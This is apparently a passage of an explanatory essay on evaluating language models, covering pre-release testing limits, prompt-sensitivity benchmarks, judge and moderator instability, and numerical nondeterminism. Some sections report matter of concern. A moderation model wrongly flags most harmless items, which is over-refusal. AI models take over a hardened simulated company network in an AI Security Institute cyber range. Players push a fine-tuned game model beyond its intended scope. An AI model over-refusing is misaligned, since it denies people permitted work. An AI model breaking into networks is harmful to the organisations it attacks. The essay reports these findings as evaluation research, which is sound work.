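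A steady index can also hide rapid changes in particular abilities, much as the average loss does. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

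The two models ran with their safeguards switched off, faced no active defenders, and got more initial access than the institute intended because of a setup error. The result therefore does not show that they could take over any well-defended company from outside. But the institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, and both models did original security research to get through.

The change may have been less sudden than the results suggest, because a complete break-in, like an exact match, requires every step to succeed. If a break-in had 30 equally difficult steps, increasing the success rate per step from 90% to 99% would raise the chance of completing it from 4% to 74%. Counting completed steps would show such progress earlier.

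### What a test before release can rule out

A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one, which proves that the model can do something under the conditions of the test. This is partly because a model that fails may still succeed occasionally. If it fails all of n independent attempts, its success rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred. Even a 1% success rate can be dangerous, because someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

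Cost limits how many attempts a tester can make. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimated that one attempt at the institute's network tests using the full allowance of 100 million tokens would cost $3,000 to $5,000 with the leading models of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the hardest network was $168. At that price, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000 instead of $300,000 to $500,000, a saving that helps attackers as well as testers.

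A failed test also shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompts, tools and training used. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the adapted harness than with the standard one. Snell and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models scored no better than chance on MMLU when prompted, but beat chance after fine-tuning. It is unclear whether fine-tuning revealed an ability they already had or taught them a new one. The distinction matters little for safety if outsiders can also fine-tune the model, so a developer that plans to publish a model's weights should test fine-tuned versions too.

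Testers may also fail to think of the right task. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text game, had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, according to Ganguli and colleagues. A test of its storytelling would have missed most of what it could do. They argue that this problem is worse in larger models, which have more abilities that nobody has tried to draw out.

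Forecasts can cover some later improvements. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict, fairly accurately, the gain that stronger models would get on school mathematics from writing out their reasoning. They could do this because the technique already existed and they could measure its effect. Tests before release cannot include techniques that nobody has invented yet, so developers need to leave a margin for error and test again when better prompts or tools appear. If the new results are worrying, a company that runs the model on its own servers can restrict access, but a developer cannot take back weights that other people have already downloaded.

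## How much answers change when the wording changes

A model's answers can change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. Tests before release usually put each question to a model in one fixed wording, but users make typing errors, leave odd spaces and phrase the same request in many ways. A model that passed a test may therefore still fail when a user asks the same question.

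Early work found very large effects. According to *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Yao Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that the order of the demonstrations in a prompt often matters more than their number. Sclar and colleagues then varied only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that by 2024 they had found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. That figure is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect.

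### Typos, padding, personas and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of changes. The researchers, most of them at Meta, altered six sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, in four ways. Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, drop function words, split words in two or run them together. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional appeal. Paraphrasing uses GPT-4o to reword the question.

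The comparison is only fair if the right answer stays the same, so the software left equations alone when it added typos. For the four riskiest word-level changes, GPT-5 compared 2,400 altered questions with the originals and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. Three experts checked a smaller sample, and GPT-5's ratings matched theirs 94% of the time. The changes were not always small, however. By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, a much higher rate than in most people's writing.

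### Hard questions and unstable answers

A model may get a question wrong because it is hard or because the wording threw it off. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues score each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then split the variance of the scores:

total variance = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within a question

In this invented example, a model answers four questions in four wordings.

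| Question | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Average | Variance within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four question averages have a variance of 0.125, which comes from differences in difficulty. The variance within questions also averages 0.125, so wording accounts for half of the total variance of 0.25. Accuracy alone would hide some of this effect, because the model scores 50% both with quotation marks and with paraphrases but gets different questions right.

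In Brittlebench, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and for more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But even an extremely reliable model can have a high share. If a model answers 100 questions in four wordings each and makes one mistake, wording accounts for 75% of its variance, because there is hardly any other variance. So the drops in accuracy are a better basis for comparing models.

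### Drops in accuracy and changes in rank

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful version of each kind of change. The last column shows the average loss across the four kinds.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
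| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

These cases are worse than typical. Claude's figure of 6.49 comes from extra spaces, while the six word-level changes lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points on average. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so any random variation between runs counts as an effect of wording.

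GPT-5 is the only model whose accuracy fell much when questions were paraphrased, but it ran with minimal reasoning. In that mode, it got 74% of the unaltered questions right, compared with 82% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Its drops are therefore weak evidence about GPT-5 as most people would use it for hard questions.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Typos lowered the rank correlation with the original order to 0.82 on average, and line breaks around the text lowered it to 0.63. Swapping two adjacent models in a list of six would lower it only to 0.94. A narrow lead on a leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that one model is better than another.

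### Right answers in the wrong format

Some of these drops probably come from the scoring. When prompts contained demonstrations and quotation marks as padding, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below the 25% or so that random guessing would give on most of the tests. The model probably often failed to put its answer between the required tags, and the scoring program ignored everything outside them.

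Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity arises in this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in their instructions and in details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. They scored multiple-choice tests with the usual rigid method, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options. They also let the models write out their answers and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each one matched the correct answer.

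How much results varied with wording depended heavily on the scoring method. On school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with rigid scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On the MATH benchmark, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent formulas, rigid scoring was about as stable as the judge, so the problem is crude matching rather than automatic scoring in general.

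Scores based on comparing the probabilities of answer options also depend on how the options are worded. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that replacing only the right answer with its highest-scoring paraphrase raised accuracy on easy science questions by 8 to 14 points, while paraphrasing only the wrong answers lowered it by 12 or 13.

Hua's findings and Brittlebench's conflict less than they seem to. Hua and colleagues did not test typos or padding. The change in Brittlebench closest to theirs was paraphrasing, and no model except GPT-5 lost more than 1.2 points from it. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found drops of 6 to 10 points in two 7-billion-parameter models. But each of these small models reworded the questions for the other, and some rewordings added or left out information.

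Scoring is a less convincing explanation for why typos lower accuracy. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, altered one word in ten and scored every version the same way. On GSM8K's school maths problems, typos from hitting neighbouring keys lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 84.5% to 70.6%, and swapping adjacent letters lowered it to 56.9%. Adding filler words such as "um" left accuracy at 84%.

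The same paper gives a reason to doubt Brittlebench's GSM8K results. Llama 3.3 70B solved 95% of the problems in a sample of 100 that Zhu and colleagues used, but only 54% in Brittlebench. Adding a persona or similar material in Brittlebench raised its score by 12 points. Brittlebench probably failed to recognise many right answers, so some of the changes in wording may have affected the format of the model's answers more than its mathematics.

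### Gains and losses that cancel out

Individual answers can change with the wording even when the average score is stable. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which the researchers take as evidence that templates hardly matter. The other 27% had a mix of right and wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, only 52% of the questions had consistent results. Rigid matching cannot explain the mixed results, because people did the marking.

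In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measured such reversals in eight open models. One language model reworded problems from three benchmarks, and a second rejected rewordings that changed the answer, which left about 20 per problem. A third model scored the results. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems in their original wording, 99.2% in at least one wording, and only 38.2% in every wording.

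This range exaggerates the instability. If a model had an independent 95% chance of success with each of 20 wordings, it would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. A model guessing at random on a four-option question would almost always be right at least once in 20 tries, so a high best-case score doesn't prove hidden knowledge. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. This is partly because a model that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points.

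Adding or altering whitespace turned 11.7% of right answers into wrong ones, and breaking a problem into a series of questions did so for 48.9%. Some of the rewordings into questions may have changed the problem's meaning. In one example, the statement that one book is 5 mm thinner than another became a question about how much thinner it is, and Phi-4 replied that there was too little information. Unless the missing number appeared elsewhere in the new version, that answer was correct. Thakur and colleagues did not have people check the rewordings.

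### Models that judge and moderate

Developers often use one model to grade another, so the wording of the grading instructions can affect many results at once. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models five versions of the same instructions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

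| Graders and instructions | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Models, same instructions repeated | 0.89 |
| People, reworded instructions | 0.80 |
| Models, reworded instructions | 0.40 |
| Models, same instructions, temperature raised to 0.7 | 0.39 |

The 0.40 is an average over tasks and models, and the paper's text gives an even lower figure, 0.24. At 0.40, rewording the instructions still changed the grades about as much as letting the models sample their answers at random.

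When the judges graded four models on factual questions, 43% of the models' positions in the ranking changed between versions of the instructions, but in one dialogue test none did. No version was clearly best on three datasets with human grades, where their correlations with people's judgements differed by at most 0.02. Averaging the grades from all five versions raised the correlation from at most 0.49 to about 0.55, but Subasic and colleagues did not test whether repeating one version five times would help as much.

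Hua and colleagues' conclusion also relies on a judge, but its task was easier because it compared each answer with a known solution. Its verdicts closely matched human verdicts, and a second judge gave nearly the same results on the science questions.

Wording can matter just as much when a model decides what to block. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items in one test. Rewording the policy lowered that rate to 49%, and swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" lowered it to 33%. The same changes moved Qwen 2.5 7B's rate only from 21% to 24% and 16%, respectively. But in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), four models showed no reliable shift in their answers when Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 262 questions about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object.

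### Training a model to ignore wording

The obvious remedy is to train a model on several wordings of each instruction. Sadrieh's master's thesis compared ways of doing this on two Llama and two Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Simply mixing the wordings usually gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably make the answers more consistent.

One reason may be that different wordings push the model's weights in different directions during training. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama, for 57% of the weights, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions. If three wordings would change the same weight by +3, +2 and −2, ordinary training would average them to +1. Sadrieh's method averages only the changes in the direction with the most support, which gives +2.5. Before this step, it drops the smallest changes.

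Sadrieh's training nearly halved the variation in scores between wordings of the same example in the two smallest models. It reduced accuracy somewhat in the small Llama but not in the small Qwen. It gave no such advantage in the two 8-billion-parameter models, but Sadrieh trained those by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, so the experiment cannot show whether size or the training method made the difference. Consistent answers can also still be wrong. In one example, the trained model gave the same wrong answer to every wording.

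Choosing the best template is no substitute for such training. In Sadrieh's tests, an average of 54% of the variation came from particular combinations of template and example, so the template that worked best for one question often did not work best for the next.

Another option is to repair the prompt. Qipeng Xie and colleagues had Qwen-plus answer 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and found that the higher an instruction's average score, the less its scores tended to vary between versions. The scale stopped at 100, which left high scores less room to vary. Rewriting instructions to include technical terms and explicit directions reduced the variation by 40.7% on programming tasks, but a rewrite may add requirements the user never had. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, automatic spelling correction recovered some of the accuracy lost to mistyped keys but reduced accuracy further when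 the typos were swapped letters.

### Model size and reasoning effort

Larger models are somewhat less sensitive to typos. In Brittlebench, typos lowered Qwen 3's score by 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters and 7.5 at 32 billion, and Llama 3.1's by 9.3 points at 8 billion and 7.1 at 70 billion. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested mostly small models, found no clear link between size and robustness to noisy text. Zhu and colleagues found a weaker effect at 70 billion parameters than in small models, but swapped letters still lowered GSM8K scores by 13 points.

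The pattern for padding is less regular. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost half as much as the 8-billion one, but among the Qwen models the middle size lost the most. Personas and other added text hurt the small Llama badly and barely affected Qwen at any size. Most models in Brittlebench lost so little from paraphrases that size could hardly help. Paraphrasing affected older models more, and larger size did not reduce the effect. According to Sadrieh, Cao and colleagues found in 2024 that the standard deviation across prompts was 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and slightly higher, at 15.6, for the 70-billion one.

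More reasoning does not reliably protect a model from typos. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning reduced the average loss from typos, missing function words and extra spaces only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning increased the loss in GPT-5.4. Mistyped keys lowered its average score on four benchmarks by 9.3 points with reasoning switched off and by 14.7 points at high effort, although it did equally well on clean text in both modes.

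Some of the typos in Zhu's tests changed numbers and therefore the question, so a model could reason perfectly and still get the wrong answer. In four smaller models, swapped characters turned 77% of right GSM8K answers into wrong ones when the swap affected a number, and 33% when it didn't. Changed numbers explain part of the damage in mathematics, but not why GPT-5.4 lost more at high effort, since both modes faced the same kind of typos.

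## Why a small change in the input can change the whole answer

Benchmarks measure how often a typo or a line break changes a model's answer, but they don't explain why. An edit can change which task the model infers from the prompt. It can also change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks next, and all the later text then builds on that token. Rounding errors in the computation can also change which token the model picks, even when the prompt stays the same.

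### Changing the task

A language model has to work out its task from the same text that supplies the data, whereas a conventional program does a fixed job and takes only the data as input. Given "What is the capital of France?", a model without instruction tuning will probably answer. Without the question mark, it may continue the question with "and when did it become the capital?"

A small change to the demonstrations can also change the whole answer. In the earlier example with reviews, swapping a third label reversed the most likely answer. Layout may matter too, because function vectors, the activations that encode a task, vary with the prompt's format.

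Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured how much the template around a question matters. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests into 12 templates and gave them to 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters. In all but the two smallest GPT-2 models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. This fits the idea that the template sets the task and the question fills in the details. But it doesn't show that templates changed most answers, because a template can raise the logits of A, B, C and D by five each without affecting the choice between them.

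### A limit on the effect of rewording

Liu and Chu also asked how far rewording could move a prediction. Take two prompts with the same meaning, and let Δh be the difference between the activations they produce at some layer. Let g be the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log-probability of the right answer changes with each activation. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the model as a straight line over this short distance:

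change in log p ≈ g · Δh

The change can then be no larger than the length of g times the length of Δh. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, this limit rose across the layers, because the length of Δh grew from almost 0 to about 70 and the gradient shrank too little to offset that growth. If the model had brought paraphrases closer together, Δh would have shrunk from layer to layer, and the limit might have shrunk too. An image classifier that Liu and Chu trained did bring pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers.

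Paraphrases can get different answers when the limit is high, but they don't have to. If g had a length of 0.1 and Δh a length of 70, the log-probability could change by up to 7, which would change the probability by a factor of about 1,100, but it would not change at all if the two vectors were at right angles. Activations in transformers also tend to get larger in later layers, which may explain part of the growth in Δh.

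The limit was higher in models that scored worse on a standard measure of prompt sensitivity, but Liu and Chu compared models only within families of two or three. They also forced Δh to zero at one layer. This made the outputs less sensitive to wording, which is unsurprising because the change makes the two computations more alike.

Liu and Chu compared different kinds of edits in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Typos shifted the activations most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. Their explanation is that a typo disrupts how the software splits a word into tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the tokens unchanged. The ranking agrees with the benchmark results, in which most models lost more accuracy from typos than from paraphrases.

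### Near-ties

Suppose the two most likely next tokens have logits of 10.00 and 9.98, so greedy decoding picks the first. If an edit to the prompt raises the second logit by 0.03, greedy decoding picks the second token instead. The edit hardly changes the probabilities. If these two tokens share all the probability, the first token's share falls from 50.5% to 49.8%. But the program adds the chosen token to the text, and every later prediction depends on it.

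Real models come even closer to a tie. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded a model giving "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. In another run on the same question with different computing settings, "know" had 49.75% and "have" 43.91%.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states that the chosen token changes exactly when some rival token's logit gains more on the leading token's logit than the original gap between them. A switch therefore depends on the logit margin as well as the size of the disturbance. Almost no rounding error is large enough to overcome a margin of 5, but changing a word in the input can move logits much further than rounding does.

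Even when switches are rare, a long text is likely to contain at least one. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of switching, the chance of at least one switch in n tokens is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens.

The 0.1% is invented, but Chu, Zhou and Zhang measured real rates in *MarginGate* (2026) for five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They kept the prompt the same and changed only how many other requests the computer processed alongside it. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed. When a token changed in the Llama and Qwen chat models, the one chosen in the other run was always among the top three candidates.

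At the 0.48% they found for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems, the formula gives a 99% chance of a switch within 1,000 tokens. But real switches are concentrated at positions with small margins. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compared five sources of rounding error and found that 94.3% of the positions where these led to different tokens had a margin of 0.25 or less, though only 4.5% of all positions had margins that small. Some texts may therefore have several near-ties and others none.

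An edit can tip a near-tie even when it is unrelated to the question. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared outputs from different chips on mathematics and science questions, and some of their tests ran past midnight. Outputs then differed for up to 37.6% of prompts in comparisons that would otherwise have shown no difference. The new date had no bearing on the questions, so it probably changed the outputs by slightly shifting the logits rather than by changing the task.

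Near-ties matter most for greedy decoding. A program that samples at a temperature of 1 picks each of two nearly equal tokens about half the time, so a small shift in their logits barely changes the range of texts it produces.

### The same prompt, different text

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding a second 4 has the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Horace He, writing for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, added the same eight numbers in many different orders and got 102 different results, although their true sum is zero.

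Models do such sums on GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once. The order of addition can change because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, although no information passes between users. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that outputs don't usually vary because a GPU adds up partial results in whatever order they finish, which is a common explanation. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

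He asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With software that fixed the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, an early version of that software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

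The long identical opening is further evidence that switches happen mostly at near-ties. If each text had a constant 0.1% chance of diverging at each token, nearly 100 of the 1,000 texts would have diverged before the end of that opening.

Most models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. Between 8 and 16, its values are 0.0625 apart, so it would store logits of 10.00 and 9.98 as the same number. *Vega-Fafnir* reports exact ties like this at 39.2% of the positions where two texts first diverge, but at only 1.5% of all positions.

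Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When it ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, more than 90% of its responses to the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 diverged between set-ups. In a 32-bit format, whose rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller, only 2.2% diverged.

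Yuan and colleagues suggest that rounding errors accumulate as the text grows. Chu and colleagues looked for this accumulation directly and did not find it. The difference between the two runs' stored activations stayed flat until the first token that differed, then jumped to between 12 and 82 times its earlier level. They also corrected the stored activations only at the positions where the tokens differed, fewer than 2.4 per text on average. This made the outputs identical again, so the divergence comes from the switched tokens rather than from a gradual buildup of rounding errors.

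Wider margins between the top two logits should then make outputs more stable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) tested this by penalising a model during training whenever the margin was too small. On school mathematics problems, the number of switched tokens fell by 35%, and the share of responses that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, and it fell more for wider target margins. Presumably some small margins reflect real uncertainty, and widening them makes the model less accurate.

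### Is this chaos?

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially while the system as a whole stays within bounds. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures the rate of growth:

difference after t steps ≈ starting difference × e^(λt)

If λ were 0.1 per token, a difference would grow about 22,000-fold in 100 tokens. If λ is negative, differences shrink. Strictly, the definition of λ requires an infinitely small starting difference and an infinitely long run.

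Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tested whether small differences grow exponentially in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They made tiny random changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model, and compared pairs of greedy responses. In about 90% of pairs, both responses began with the same tokens. While the tokens matched, the internal difference stayed small and sometimes shrank, which gives a negative growth exponent. The responses quickly diverged after the first token that differed.

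Exponential curves generally fitted these jumps badly, and Jaca and colleagues accept that discrete tokens prevent a reliable overall estimate of λ. They still conclude that the model operates near the edge of chaos, partly because its internal states trace patterns like those of known chaotic systems. Their clearest result is that the responses never diverged when each token could attend only to itself. They also did not diverge with certain medium-sized attention windows, because the altered prompt had moved out of reach before the difference changed any token.

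Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied much smaller changes to the embeddings in Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They divided the change in the model's final internal state by the change in the input and found three regimes.

| Regime | Change in the input | Effect on the final state |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Too small to survive rounding | None at all |
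| Chaotic | Just large enough to alter some rounded values | Erratic jumps, whatever the direction of the change |
| Signal-dominated | Large enough to outweigh rounding errors | Follows the model's real sensitivity |

Higher precision moved the boundaries between the regimes to smaller input changes but did not remove them. In the chaotic regime, the ratio of the change in the final state to the change in the input could exceed a million, even when the final state moved very little. For example, the ratio is a million if rounding moves the final state by 0.0001 after an input change of 0.0000000001. When Islam and colleagues averaged 100 runs with a little random noise, the ratio for one prompt fell from over 900 to about 600. The network's equations give a maximum of 615, so the excess in the original ratio was rounding noise.

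Such tiny movements change the output only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted one input to create a near-tie, then tested a fine grid of points around it. Neighbouring points gave different tokens about 16% of the time. On ordinary prompts, the top token led by 0.5 to 1 logits on average, and the same tiny changes hardly affected its lead. The 16% figure applies only near a tie, and the grid test did not measure how often ties occur.

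The evidence of chaos is much better in a system without discrete tokens. In Jones (2026), *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, the program feeds the model an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the model's own probabilities, instead of choosing one token. Small differences therefore survive from one step to the next. Models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters either settled into a repeating cycle or wandered with a positive Lyapunov exponent, depending on the temperature and on a vector added to their activations. In the smallest model, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations into batches altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic runs, but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. Jones stresses that ordinary text generation is a different system.

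Discrete tokens are a better reason than finite precision to deny that ordinary generation is chaotic. A difference too small to change a token does not appear in the text and has no steady way to grow. Responses also end, so there is no long run over which to measure λ, and nobody can edit a prompt by less than one character. Finite precision alone is a poor reason. A computer has a finite number of states, so any deterministic program must repeat itself if it runs long enough, but this is equally true of a weather simulation, and the equations behind it are chaotic.

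The effect of higher precision suggests that "branching" describes ordinary generation more accurately than "chaos". If differences grew exponentially at a rate of λ per token, making rounding errors 65,000 times smaller would delay the split by only about 11/λ tokens, or 110 tokens for λ = 0.1, and long responses would still diverge. If responses split at near-ties between tokens, smaller errors would make splits rare. Yuan and colleagues' reasoning model often wrote thousands of tokens, yet higher precision cut the share of diverging responses from over 90% to 2.2%, which fits branching.

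### Different text, same answer

Two branches can lead to the same conclusion. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct for Feynman's birthplace. Over 90% of the reasoning model's responses to MATH500 diverged, but its accuracy across the 12 set-ups had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point. Some right answers may have become wrong while wrong ones became right, but many such changes would probably have moved the accuracy more.

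On AIME 2024, a harder mathematics contest, the standard deviation was 9 percentage points, or fewer than three of the 30 problems. The length of the model's responses to the same problem varied widely, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. A reasoning model writes more, so there are more places where its text can branch, though a longer response also gives it more chances to correct a mistake.

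### Does emergence make responses hard to foresee?

The case for linking this sensitivity to emergence is strongest when emergence means behaviour that nobody constructed, as Bommasani and colleagues use the term. A programmer can read a spelling checker's code to see what a missing comma will do, but the developers of a language model have a training objective and billions of weights, neither of which gives them a usable rule about commas.

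In-context learning lets any part of the input act as an instruction, so a developer cannot list the parts that don't matter. A more capable model's answers can also depend more on the prompt. When Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels on the examples in a prompt, only the stronger models followed the swapped labels. Someone who knew only the small models would have expected the swap to make little difference.

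Knowing a program's rules does not always let you predict its output. A cryptographic hash function is a short, public program that turns any text into a string of digits, designed so that changing one character scrambles the whole result. Nobody can tell what it will produce without running it. A trained language model is also fully specified, and anyone who has the weights can run it, but we lack a short description that predicts its answers. Emergence, in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, would provide one.

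The evidence on model size also counts against a general link between sensitivity and emergence. If sensitivity came from abilities that appear only in large models, small models should have little of it. Yet all of Liu and Chu's models were small, and in the benchmark results typos lowered accuracy somewhat less in larger models. Rounding is unrelated to emergence because it can affect any program, trained or not, that adds numbers in a varying order and then picks the largest total. Chu and colleagues' switching rates on mathematics problems show no clear trend with size. The rates were 0.36% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.48% for one with 8 billion, and 0.67% for a Qwen model with 7 billion and 0.47% for one with 14 billion.

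Some of this instability is predictable. Chu and colleagues made every output in their tests reproducible by rechecking only the tokens with small margins, which were 18.6% of tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 15.1% for the larger Qwen model. The margin shows where a text might branch, but it can't be used to predict how the text would continue from there.

This sensitivity may have a narrower connection with emergence as Jason Wei and colleagues use the term, to mean an ability that appears unexpectedly with scale. While a model is still acquiring an ability, its right and wrong answers probably have similar logits, so a small change in the input can switch it from one to the other. The gap between the logits should widen as the model masters the task. Answers would then be least stable around the time the ability appears, and more stable in larger or better-trained models. Researchers could test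 this by asking reworded questions at successive checkpoints of one training run, using some tasks where accuracy jumps and others where it improves steadily. If both kinds of task were equally sensitive at the same level of accuracy, the sensitivity would come from partial mastery rather than from the suddenness of the jump.
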